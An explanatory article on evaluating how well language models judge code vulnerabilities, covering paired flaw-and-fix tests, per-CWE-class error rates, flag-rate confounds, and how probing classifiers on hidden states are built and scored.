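# Probing classifiers and attention attribution for predicting which vulnerability classes a language model will misjudge

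## What does it mean to predict a language model's misjudgements of code?

A large language model is a program trained on text and code to predict what comes next. It can judge whether a piece of software contains a security flaw, but it sometimes misses a real flaw or reports one in sound code, and it makes these mistakes more often with some kinds of flaw than with others. Predicting its misjudgements means identifying where it will make these mistakes before anyone tests or audits the code. One line of research tries to do this using the numbers the model computes while it processes the code.

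Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* that language models have found zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in real systems. But attempts to sort single functions into vulnerable and safe still go badly. The model may contain the relevant information in a form that its answer does not reflect, which is some reason to look inside it.

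### Vulnerabilities, CVE entries and CWE classes

A vulnerability is a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker can read private data, alter data that shouldn't change, or take a service down. This definition comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme and is reproduced in NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022). The programme gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw in the same versions of a product. It published more than 40,000 in 2024, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025).

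"Vulnerability class" here means a type of mistake listed in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), such as CWE-89, SQL injection, or CWE-787, writing outside a block of memory. A CVE entry identifies a single instance of such a mistake. The list is hosted by MITRE, an American non-profit, whose *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* recounts how a forerunner sorted some 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types. The current edition, MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0*, has 956.

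The following C function, shortened from an example in MITRE's *CWE-129*, has a flaw of a very ordinary kind.

```c
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    if (index < len) {
        return array[index];
    }
    return -1;
}
```

C does not check array positions by itself. The programmer allowed for an `index` that is too large and forgot that it might be negative. If an attacker can choose `index` and sends -3, the program reads memory that lies before the array, which may hold something private. The fix changes one line:

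```c
    if (index >= 0 && index < len) {
```

MITRE lists this one mistake under three numbers: CWE-129 for failing to validate the index, CWE-839 for a range check with no minimum, and CWE-127 for the read before the start of the buffer. The classes also nest. MITRE's *CWE-787* places out-of-bounds writes under the broader CWE-119, and stack and heap overflows under CWE-787. Datasets do not always follow this hierarchy; the C data of Melo and colleagues, for example, have CWE-119 and CWE-787 as separate labels. The classes whose error rates one hopes to predict therefore depend partly on the labeller's choices.

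Whether `get_value` is dangerous also depends on code outside it. If every caller makes sure that `index` is not negative, no attacker can reach the flaw. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites a manual inspection that found many functions to be vulnerable only through their calling context. Some answers about a lone function are therefore marked wrong even though the function's text doesn't contain enough information to determine the right answer.

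### Asking for a verdict

The model's answer about a piece of code is its verdict, and a misjudgement is a wrong verdict, either a missed flaw or a false alarm. Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed 227 studies and found that 156 of them put a yes-or-no question, on the lines of "Is the following code vulnerable?". Another common format, in 90 studies, asks which class of flaw the code contains. Only 27 ask about one named class at a time. (A study may use several formats.)

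Cichoń and Dmitruk prompt the model to act as a security vulnerability analyst, give it one function, and require a first line that is exactly "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable", followed by a short justification. They ask three times, with some randomness in the output, and take the majority verdict. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, use a simpler method for a related question, whether a program meets its specification. They require a one-word answer and take whichever of "Yes" and "No" the model gives the higher probability. This helps anyone studying the model's internals, because the verdict forms at a single known point in the computation.

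### What there is to read inside a model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. In the example, `index`, `<` and `len` would be roughly a token each. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises every list. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state. It is typically thousands of numbers long, and few of those numbers mean anything on their own. The last token's hidden state after the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token, and so for the verdict.

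Information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head assigns attention weights that add up to 1 across the tokens available to it, and blends information from those tokens in those proportions. At `array[index]`, for instance, a head might put most of its weight on the comparison one line above.

In models that generate text, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The vulnerable and fixed functions in the example therefore have identical hidden states at every layer, up to and including the words `if (index`, provided the prompt before them is the same. Any trace of the missing check must appear in later tokens. Researchers often read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt because it can contain information from the whole function and the question.

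A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states without changing the model. They run many functions through the model, save a hidden state for each, attach a label such as "vulnerable" or "safe", and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the hidden state. If the formula also works on functions it was not fitted on, the hidden states carry information about the label, but the model may not use that information when it answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk, who trained such a probe, note that they did not test whether the model uses what their probe found.

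Attention attribution scores tokens, lines of code or attention heads by how the model attends. The simplest version adds up the attention weight that each line receives. Others combine the weights with a measure of how much the output would change if the attention changed. The result is a ranking, perhaps with the `if` line of `get_value` at the top and the closing brace at the bottom. Predicting a misjudgement from the ranking requires a further rule, for example that a verdict is suspect when the flawed line ranks low, but this particular rule only works for someone who already knows which line is flawed. A large weight also doesn't show what the model did with the information it took from that line.

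### Three targets that are easy to confuse

One might use probing classifiers and attention attribution to try to predict whether the code is vulnerable, whether the model's verdict on it is right, or which vulnerability classes have the highest error rates. Succeeding at the first does not mean succeeding at either of the others, and assuming that it does causes a good deal of confusion.

A predictor of vulnerability is another detector, since it predicts whether the code is vulnerable regardless of the model's verdict. Verdict correctness is whether that verdict matches the code's actual status. Campos and colleagues define it formally for program correctness, and the same definition works for vulnerability. If *y* = 1 means the code is vulnerable and *v* = 1 means the model calls it vulnerable, the verdict is correct exactly when *v* = *y*. A model that answers "not vulnerable" to both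 versions of `get_value` is wrong about the original and right about the fix.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. It uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe scores five functions, and the model gives its own verdict on each.

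| Function | Probe's score | Is the code vulnerable? | Model's verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | vulnerable | yes |
| B | 0.7 | no | vulnerable | no |
| C | 0.6 | yes | not vulnerable | no |
| D | 0.4 | yes | not vulnerable | no |
| E | 0.2 | no | not vulnerable | yes |

If the target is vulnerability, the three vulnerable functions (A, C and D) and the two safe ones (B and E) form six pairs. A scores higher than both B and E, while C and D score higher than E but lower than B. The vulnerable function scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. If the target is instead whether the model's verdict is correct, the same scores give an AUROC of 0.5. The verdicts on A and E are correct and those on B, C and D are wrong, so there are again six pairs. A scores higher than all three functions with wrong verdicts, and E scores lower than all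 three. The probe's score therefore carries some information about whether the code is vulnerable but is no better than chance at identifying wrong verdicts.

The same scores might predict errors better if used differently. In this table the model's verdicts happen to follow a cut-off between 0.6 and 0.7, and the errors mostly lie close to it, so distance from the cut-off would be a decent guide. But that is a different predictor and needs its own test. One could also distrust the verdict wherever the probe disagrees with it. A perfect probe would settle every case that way, leaving no reason to ask the model. The value of an imperfect probe depends largely on whether it and the model err on the same functions. If the probe is right 65% of the time, the verdict is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, then the verdict is wrong in about 55% of disagreements and 26% of agreements,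 so disagreement is a useful warning. If they tend to fail on the same functions, agreement is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

A class error rate is an average, so it doesn't identify which individual cases a model will misjudge. If a model misses 60% of integer overflows and 20% of SQL injections, those figures are enough to rank the two classes by error rate, but not to predict which of ten overflows the model will miss. Conversely, a score that separates right verdicts from wrong ones well within each class can still be too high or too low for a class as a whole. A probe that recognises integer overflows also doesn't necessarily predict how often the model misjudges them.

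AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show where to set the threshold between "vulnerable" and "safe", or how often a decision made at that threshold would be right.

### The paired test

A model's misjudgements are hard to measure because the labels in vulnerability datasets are often wrong. Much of the research relies on PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions that Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built from public records of security fixes in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. It holds 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions and covers 140 CWE classes. Earlier datasets usually labelled every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable, although such fixes often tidy up unrelated code. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable only if it is the only one the fix changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability points to it.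 When the researchers checked samples of 50 vulnerable functions by hand, the labels from these two rules were correct 86% and 92% of the time, respectively. For four older, automatically labelled datasets, the figures ranged from 25% to 60%.

Even with good labels, plain accuracy is a poor measure, because with those proportions a program that answers "not vulnerable" to everything is right 97% of the time. Ding and colleagues therefore matched vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and kept 5,480 pairs in which the two texts are at least 80% the same. They counted a pair as correct only when a model flagged the vulnerable function and cleared the fix. `get_value` and its one-line repair would make a typical pair. StarCoder2, an open code model that they trained further on PrimeVul, had an accuracy of 97% but got only 2.3% of pairs right. It cleared both functions in 88% of pairs.

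Each pair has four possible outcomes. The table shows the share of each that Cichoń and Dmitruk measured for GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, on 1,000 pairs from several sources. It also shows the shares expected from flagging functions at random at GPT-5.2's rate of 88%.

| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version | GPT-5.2 | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | flagged | cleared | 11% | 10% |
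| Both flagged | flagged | flagged | 82% | 78% |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared | 5% | 1% |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged | 2% | 10% |

The guesser's column follows from its flag rate, the share of functions it calls vulnerable regardless of whether they are. At flag rate *p*, it flags both versions with probability *p*² and clears both with probability (1 − *p*)². It gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reverses them with the same probability. GPT-5.2 scores almost the same as the guesser on the "both right" row, but it reverses fewer pairs, because when it treats the two versions differently, it is usually right. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract reversed pairs from correct ones, which leaves GPT-5.2 with 9 points and the guesser with none.

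*TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, varies the test by showing the model both versions of a function together and requiring a label for each, so the model can compare them. Judging a function alone is a different task, so scores from the two formats should not be ranked together.

Pairing flawed functions with their repaired versions also allows a fair count by class. A function that never had a flaw belongs to no CWE class, so a false alarm about it cannot be counted against one. The repaired `get_value` takes the class of the flaw it used to contain. Without the repaired versions, a class-by-class comparison counts only missed flaws, so a model that flags everything appears to make no errors in any class.

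## Which vulnerability classes do language models misjudge most?

No vulnerability class has been the hardest in every study. In one set of Python projects, models did well on code injection and badly on access control, but in another study scores for the two groups were equal. Most class scores are based on 50 or fewer pairs of functions. Many also depend on how readily a model flags a certain kind of code, which differs from its ability to tell a flaw from its fix.

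### Injection flaws and missing access checks

*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) reports the widest gap between classes. It tested an agent in which a planner model forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong with a function and a smaller model searches the project's full code for evidence. After about ten rounds, the planner gives its verdict. The test set has 100 pairs from Python vulnerabilities that became public between 2021 and 2025.

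With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, the agent got 69% of pairs right for CWE-79 (cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code inserted by an attacker) and 71% for CWE-94 (code injection). Across three planners, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2, it got 43% to 57% right for CWE-502 (rebuilding objects from untrusted data), 14% to 29% for CWE-20 (improper input validation) and 0% to 20% for CWE-284 (improper access control).

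Sun and Meng's explanation is that injection flaws have a visible data flow from untrusted input to a dangerous operation, while access-control flaws consist of something missing from the code. Their example is a `publish` method that calls `require_permission(identity, "publish")`. This call checks whether the user may publish in general, but not whose draft it is, so an attacker can publish someone else's. The fix adds `record=draft` to the call. The original method looks correct until one sees that similar methods elsewhere in the project pass that argument.

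This is plausible, but the division is not clean. Cross-site scripting usually happens because the programmer forgot to neutralise the input, which is also a missing protection, and Sun and Meng themselves list inadequate output encoding among the flaws of absence. The samples are also tiny. The 69% is nine pairs out of 13, and the 71% is five out of seven. The five largest classes in the test set have 13, 10, 7, 7 and 7 pairs, so the 20% for CWE-284 must be one pair out of five. The 95% confidence intervals for nine out of 13 (about 42% to 87%) and one out of five (about 4% to 62%) overlap.

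*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found no such gap. Its framework, CORRECT, gives a model the function along with the functions it calls, the relevant type declarations and other context. The study scored 13 models by F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of flawed functions that the model flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are right). A flag on a flawed function counted only if a second model, GPT-4o, judged that the explanation matched the documented flaw. On 50 pairs each, the best F1 was 0.605 for both access control (CWE-284) and improper neutralisation (CWE-707), the group that includes injection.

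The grouping may explain part of the disagreement. In MITRE's hierarchy, CWE-707 contains CWE-79 and CWE-94, where DeepSeek-V3.2 did best in DREA, but also CWE-20, where all three planners did badly, so an average over the whole group could easily fall in the middle. The prompts also differ. CORRECT includes the true class in the list of flaws to look for and marks the relevant lines with a comment. A model told to look for an access-control flaw, and shown roughly where, has less need to work out what should have been there. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so these explanations are guesses.

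### Memory errors, arithmetic and exceptional conditions

CORRECT covers ten top-level groups of the CWE list. The table gives the best F1 that any of the models reached in each.

| Group | Pairs | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-682, incorrect calculation (such as integer overflow) | 50 | 0.713 |
| CWE-664, improper control of a resource (such as out-of-bounds access) | 50 | 0.700 |
| CWE-691, insufficient control flow management (such as infinite loops) | 50 | 0.681 |
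| CWE-710, poor adherence to coding standards (such as null pointer dereference) | 50 | 0.667 |
| CWE-284, improper access control | 50 | 0.605 |
| CWE-707, improper neutralisation | 50 | 0.605 |
| CWE-435, improper interaction between components | 10 | 0.556 |
| CWE-693, protection mechanism failure | 30 | 0.524 |
| CWE-703, improper handling of exceptional conditions | 50 | 0.479 |
| CWE-697, incorrect comparison | 10 | 0.400 |

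Li and colleagues conclude that models do best on common flaws with simple, fixed patterns and struggle with rare ones. The low score for protection mechanism failure gives Sun and Meng's explanation some support, but the fairly high score for null pointer dereference counts against it, since that flaw is often just a missing check. Because each score is the best of 13, different rows of the table may come from different models, so forecasting a particular model's errors would require that model's own scores.

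Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, divide the classes differently. Two of them independently sorted the 14 most common classes in PrimeVul's test set of 435 pairs. They called a class reasoning-dependent if finding the flaw requires tracking the program's state, the lifetime of objects, unusual control flow or the conditions for safe arithmetic, and pattern-matchable if the flaw has a recognisable surface form, such as a memory copy with no length check. With a neutral prompt, four models averaged 91% recall on the pattern-matchable classes and 79% on the reasoning-dependent ones.

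The two studies agree that out-of-bounds access is relatively easy and that exceptional conditions are relatively hard, but they disagree about integer overflow and null pointer dereference. Li and colleagues label both as simple patterns and found high scores for the groups that contain them, while Shahriar and colleagues label both as dependent on reasoning.

A class's error rate also changes with the wording of the question. Shahriar and colleagues kept the code fixed and varied the sentence before it. One version asked the model to verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines, and another asked it to identify potential violations. Between these two wordings, recall differed by 30 points on average for reachable assertions (CWE-617), where an attacker can trigger a built-in check that crashes the program, and by 12 points for out-of-bounds writes.

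A second pair of wordings mentioned consequences, either that clearing safe code keeps development moving or that missing a flaw can lead to a breach. The recall gaps between these two wordings were 33 points for reachable assertions and 26 for out-of-bounds writes. Integer overflow had the fourth-largest gap of the 14 classes under the first pair of wordings but the smallest under the second. The rank correlation between the two orderings is only about 0.48. The gaps show only how much recall changes with the wording, but a class whose recall can change by 30 points has no single error rate to predict. Some classes have barely more than eight samples, so chance probably explains part of the difference in order.

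The ranking changes again when a model must name the vulnerability class instead of deciding whether the code is vulnerable. In *Can Open Large Language Models Catch Vulnerabilities?*, Lopes, Gasiba and colleagues gave three older models, Llama 3, Codestral and DeepSeek-R1, 100 vulnerable functions from each of eight classes and a list of the eight to choose from. The models named the right class 16% to 17% of the time, against 12.5% for random choice. None of them ever answered CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. However, the list also included CWE-119, the broader class that contains CWE-787, and CWE-119 was one of Llama 3's two habitual answers. A model that answered CWE-119 for an out-of-bounds write would be marked wrong even though that class correctly describes the code.

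### When the flag rate looks like skill

The same three models flagged between 83% and 97% of the vulnerable functions, but also between 58% and 75% of the safe ones. The guesser from the paired test, which Cichoń and Dmitruk call the null model, helps show how much of a class score could come from a general tendency to flag. It flags every function with the same probability *p*, so it flags both versions of a pair with probability *p*². It gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reverses it with the same probability.

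Its F1 also depends only on *p*. Among *n* pairs, the model correctly flags *np* flawed functions, misses *n*(1 − *p*) and raises *np* false alarms. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by twice the correct flags plus the false alarms and the misses:

F1 = 2*np* / (2*np* + *np* + *n*(1 − *p*)) = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*)

F1 therefore rises with the flag rate and reaches 0.67 for a model that flags everything.

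Now let the flag rate differ by class. The model flags 80% of functions in class A and 30% in class B, perhaps because the code in class A is full of memory operations and looks dangerous. It still can't tell a flaw from its fix. With 100 pairs in each class, the expected results are:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 80% | 30% |
| Recall | 80% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 30% |
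| F1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Both flagged | 64 | 9 |
| Both cleared | 4 | 49 |
| Correct pairs | 16 | 21 |
| Reversed pairs | 16 | 21 |
| Net score | 0 | 0 |

The model has no ability in either class, and the net score (correct pairs minus reversed pairs) is the only performance measure in the table that shows this. Recall or F1 alone would make class B look like a blind spot, and correct pairs alone would make class A look slightly harder.

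For any model, the net score also equals recall minus the false-alarm rate. Recall counts the correct pairs and the pairs with both versions flagged, while the false-alarm rate counts the reversed pairs and the pairs with both versions flagged. Subtracting cancels the pairs with both flagged. Net scores can therefore be calculated for studies that don't report them. The next table gives the calculated scores for the eight models that Shahriar and colleagues tested with a neutral prompt.

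| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 80% | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 86% | 4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 82% | 83% | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 63% | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52% | 49% | 3 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 39% | 38% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 28% | 5 |

Recall ranges from 33% to 92% across models, but almost all of that variation comes from how often each model flags code as vulnerable. Llama 4 catches nearly three times as many flaws as DeepSeek V3.1 but is worse at telling them from their fixes. When Shahriar and colleagues changed the wording, or added cues such as the author's reputation, false alarms rose by 0.994 points on average for every extra point of recall. Their comparison of classes, 91% against 79%, uses only recall. The higher figure for pattern-matchable flaws could mean that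 models understand these flaws better, or that they flag that kind of code more often whether or not it has been fixed.

Cichoń and Dmitruk ran the largest test of this kind, with 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. For 37 of the models, the 95% confidence interval of the net score includes zero, so their correct pairs can't be distinguished from luck. The flag rates of those 37 range from 3% to 100%. One of them, DeepHat-V1-7B, a model tuned for security work, flagged nearly every function and got an F1 of 0.667, close to GPT-5.2's 0.672. Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower F1, 0.628, but a higher net score than GPT-5.2, 16 points to 9. The best net scores were about 22 points, from Grok 4.3 and a modified version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

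The null model does fail in one respect. It treats the two verdicts on a pair as independent, and for 64 of the 68 models they were not: both versions got the same answer more often than independence predicts. In the median model, the share of pairs with both versions flagged was 5.5 points higher than *p*². Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that verdicts depend on the text the two versions have in common, which is most of it. (The models' hidden states do carry some information about the difference, as a probe on the same pairs found.)

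Differences between classes could produce this pattern. Pooling classes A and B from the example gives an overall flag rate of 55%. A guesser with that single rate would flag both versions in about 30% of pairs, but in the pooled data both are flagged in 36.5%. That excess of about 6 points is close to the median model's. Differences between projects, or between long and short functions, would have the same effect, and Cichoń and Dmitruk do not break their results down by class, so it is unknown how much of the variation in flag rate is due to class.

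If a model rarely flags a certain kind of code, it will miss most of the flaws there and raise few false alarms. A forecast based only on the model's past flag rate will therefore correctly predict a high miss rate. A forecast meant to identify where a model can't tell flawed code from safe code should predict both kinds of error, or the net score, better than the flag rate alone does.

Under the null model, a fixed-rate guesser gets at most 25% of pairs right, at *p* = 0.5. Even at that rate, it would match or beat DeepSeek-V3.2's DREA result on cross-site scripting, nine out of 13, only about once in a thousand attempts, so that result is very unlikely to come from the model's flag rate. The DREA scores of 0% to 20% on access control are about what a guesser would get, but with only about five pairs, they are consistent with either no ability or moderate ability to tell flaw from fix.

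### How many pairs a class needs

If a model gets a share *c* of pairs right and reverses a share *r*, the standard error of its net score over *n* pairs is the square root of (*c* + *r* − (*c* − *r*)²)/*n*. A fairly good model by the standards above might get 25% of pairs right and reverse 5%, for a net score of 20 points. With ten pairs in a class, the 95% margin of error on that score is about 32 points. With 50 pairs it is 14 points, so even CORRECT's larger groups are too small to reliably distinguish a net score of 20 from one of 10. A 5-point margin requires about 400 pairs in a single class, as many as Li and colleagues used for all ten groups together.

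Comparing many classes at once makes a ranking less reliable, because even if 14 classes are equally difficult, chance alone will put some at the top and some at the bottom. A ranking from one small test set is weak evidence until it reappears in another, preferably with the same model, prompt and programming language, all of which differ across the rankings above.

### Agents that can search the whole repository

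Models can judge vulnerabilities more accurately with access to the repository than from a single function. In DREA, this access raised the share of correct pairs from 19% to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 26% to 34% for GLM-4.7 and from 21% to 30% for GPT-5.2. Their net scores also rose, from 7 to 35 points, 11 to 21 and 17 to 25 respectively, so the gain did not come only from flagging more code as vulnerable.

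More code alone did not help. When Sun and Meng gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the whole file, it got 26% of pairs right. When they let it search the repository without the smaller model to filter what it found, it got 24% right and raised false alarms on 64% of the fixed functions. The agent used about 1.7 million tokens on the flaws it missed, compared with 1.2 million on those it caught. Sun and Meng take this as a sign that reasoning is the bottleneck, but it may also just mean that hard cases take more tokens.

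Models gave an explanation that did not match the documented one for 26% to 55% of the flaws they correctly flagged, depending on the model and whether it had access to the repository. The wrong explanations usually cited insufficient input validation, whatever the actual class. A class's pair score can therefore overstate how often the model identified that class of flaw.

Which flaws agents miss also depends on their instructions. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), a November study of agents that scan whole repositories, found that all three models consistently missed flaws in business logic (the application's own rules, such as who may cancel an order) and resource exhaustion, where an attacker uses up memory or processing time. It suggests the models and the prompt are both heavily biased towards authorisation flaws. This is nearly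 the reverse of DREA, where access control had the lowest scores.

The agents in that study also missed known vulnerabilities in outside libraries, but finding those requires looking up version numbers in a database, and the agents had no tool for that. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed nine flaws but reported an average of five other problems in each of those cases. The scoring gave credit only for the one recorded flaw in each case.

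Results for agents vary with the task. *VulnGym* (August 2026), a benchmark, finds that coding agents are still limited at finding vulnerabilities in a repository from start to finish. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Claude Code running the GLM-5.3 model succeeds in 84.5% of tasks on CyberGym, where agents must reproduce real vulnerabilities. Reproducing a known flaw is a different problem from deciding whether a function has one. An agent that can run the code can also check its guesses, so a class that a model misjudges from the text of one function may be much less of a problem for the same model working as an agent.

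## How is a probing classifier built and scored on code?

Researchers can train a probe to predict either whether code is vulnerable or whether the model's verdict on it is right. The procedure is the same except for the labels, and it involves several choices, such as which layer to read, that can greatly change the result.

### From many token vectors to one

A 500-token function produces 16,000 hidden states in a 32-layer model. A simple probe needs one fixed-length vector per function, so researchers usually take one layer at a time and combine, or pool, the token vectors from that layer.

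Suppose a function has three tokens, with hidden states (1, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 2). Using only the last token gives (1, 2), averaging the three states gives (2, 1), and taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (4, 2).

The last token reflects the rest of the function only as far as attention has carried information to it. The mean covers every token but dilutes local evidence. If a flaw affects 10 tokens out of 2,000, those tokens get 0.5% of the weight. The maximum keeps a strong local signal, but also any stray large value. As a compromise, one probe in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) scores each token, averages the scores within windows of 16 tokens, and takes the highest average.

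Some probes score the tokens before pooling. The maximum probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) scores every token and keeps the highest score. When a linear probe pools by averaging, scoring before or after pooling gives the same result, because the average of the token scores equals the score of the averaged activations.

A probe can also learn which tokens to weight. *ReLope* (2026), which predicts whether a model that reads text and images will answer correctly, trains one extra vector *q* for this purpose. Token *t*, with hidden state *hₜ*, gets the weight

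αₜ = exp(*q*·*hₜ*) / Σₛ exp(*q*·*hₛ*)

and the pooled vector is the weighted sum Σₜ αₜ*hₜ*. The dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Training starts with *q* close to zero, which makes the weights nearly equal, so the probe begins close to mean pooling and departs from it only as far as the labels push it. This is a small attention mechanism inside the probe. It does not show where the model itself attends.

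### Three ways to find a direction

Logistic regression turns a pooled vector *h* into a probability:

P(vulnerable | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

Fitting chooses the weights *w* and the offset *b* that make the observed labels most probable. This assumes that the log-odds of being vulnerable rise linearly along *w*. Because the fit adjusts all the weights together, it can give less weight to numbers that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to vulnerability.

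The probe can also overfit badly. With 4,096 numbers per vector and only 2,000 functions, a linear formula can nearly always reproduce any set of labels, including random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, usually setting the strength of the penalty with a constant *C*, where a smaller value means a stronger penalty. Cichoń and Dmitruk used *C* = 0.5. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tried three values on each of five models, and the smallest, 0.01, performed best on all five.

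The mean-difference direction needs no fitting procedure. It is the average hidden state of the vulnerable functions minus that of the fixed ones:

*d* = mean(*h* | vulnerable) − mean(*h* | fixed)

A new function's score is its projection onto this direction, *d*·*h* / |*d*|. The method assumes that the two groups differ mainly by a shift, and it does not account for the spread within each group. Any average difference between the groups also enters *d*, so if fixes tend to make functions longer, *d* will partly reflect length.

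Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from the difference within each pair, δᵢ = *vᵢ* − *fᵢ*, where *vᵢ* is the vulnerable version and *fᵢ* the fixed one. It subtracts the average difference and finds the unit vector *u* along which the remainders vary most:

*u* maximises Σᵢ (*u*·(δᵢ − mean(δ)))²

PCA does not determine which end of *u* means "vulnerable", so researchers choose the sign that fits the majority of labelled examples. The method assumes that the property of interest causes most of the variation between pairs. If every difference is taken in the same order, vulnerable minus fixed, PCA's centring step subtracts *d*, the shift that the pairs have in common. Mixing the order within pairs avoids this.

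### A worked example

The table shows three invented pairs with two-number hidden states and each method's scores for them. The first vector is the mean of the three token vectors above.

| Pair | Version | Hidden state | Mean-difference score | PCA score | Logistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vulnerable | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | fixed | (1, 3) | 1 | −3 | 0.28 |
| 2 | vulnerable | (4, 5) | 4 | −5 | 0.50 |
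| 2 | fixed | (3, 2) | 3 | −2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | vulnerable | (6, 2) | 6 | −2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | fixed | (5, 3) | 5 | −3 | 0.63 |

The vulnerable functions average (4, 2.67) and the fixed ones (3, 2.67), so *d* = (1, 0) and each function's mean-difference score is its first number. The vulnerable version scores higher in all three pairs.

The within-pair differences are (1, −2), (1, 3) and (1, −1). Subtracting their average, (1, 0), leaves (0, −2), (0, 3) and (0, −1), which vary only in the second number, so PCA returns (0, 1). The majority rule flips this to (0, −1) because the vulnerable version has the lower second number in two of the three pairs. This direction is right for pairs 1 and 3 and wrong for pair 2. Two correct pairs out of three is not an achievement, because choosing the sign by majority guarantees that at least half the pairs used for fitting are correct.

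Logistic regression without a penalty gives *w* ≈ (0.375, −0.087) and *b* ≈ −1.08. For the first function, *w*·*h* + *b* = 0.750 − 0.087 − 1.08 ≈ −0.42, which corresponds to a probability of 0.40.

The probe ranks every pair correctly, so its within-pair ranking is 100%. Its AUROC is only 0.67, because the fixed function in pair 3 outscores the vulnerable functions in pairs 1 and 2. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies three of the six functions correctly, which is no better than chance. The vulnerable function in pair 2 narrowly misses the cut-off, with a score of 0.496.

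The measures differ because within-pair ranking depends only on *w*·(*v* − *f*). The offset *b* cancels, as does anything both versions share, such as the project's coding style. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses this by training its ranking probes directly on differences between hidden states, with no offset. A probe that ranks pairs well is useful for deciding which of two versions is riskier, but a reviewer with a single function needs a threshold that works across functions.

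### Why probes are usually linear

Melo and colleagues use logistic regression because a more powerful probe could learn to detect vulnerabilities itself. Hidden states contain a great deal of information about the code, so the success of a large network trained on them would be weak evidence of what the original model had computed. They add that oversized probes can memorise even arbitrary labels. A linear probe also has the same form as the model's own last step, which computes the scores for the next token as a linear function of the final hidden state.

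Melo and colleagues also argue that a low linear score reflects how the model organises the information, not the weakness of the probe. That seems too strong, because too few examples, the wrong layer or the wrong pooling would also produce a low score.

A small nonlinear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or two hidden layers, can find combinations that a linear probe misses. For example, a high first number might indicate a flaw and a low one safe code when the second number is positive, with the reverse true when the second number is negative. No single direction can separate flawed from safe code in this case, but an MLP with a few hidden units can.

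The gain from using an MLP probe instead of logistic regression seems to be small and to depend on the model. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, 2026) compared the two on a related task, predicting from the prompt alone whether the code a model was about to write would work and be secure. The five best configurations were all logistic regressions for each of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, and all MLPs for Qwen3-Coder, though Qwen3-Coder's best AUROC in that search, 0.671, was the lowest of the three.

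### Keeping related code together

To test whether a probe generalises, researchers usually divide the data into five parts, or folds. They fit the probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, repeating this until every fold has been scored once. Assigning functions to folds at random is not good enough for code, because many functions are closely related.

Both members of a pair, the vulnerable function and its fix, should be in the same fold. The two texts are nearly identical, so a probe trained on the vulnerable version and tested on the fix is in effect tested on a training example with the label reversed. This can make the score too high or too low. Splitting a pair also means that different probes score the two versions, so comparing those scores doesn't cleanly test either probe.

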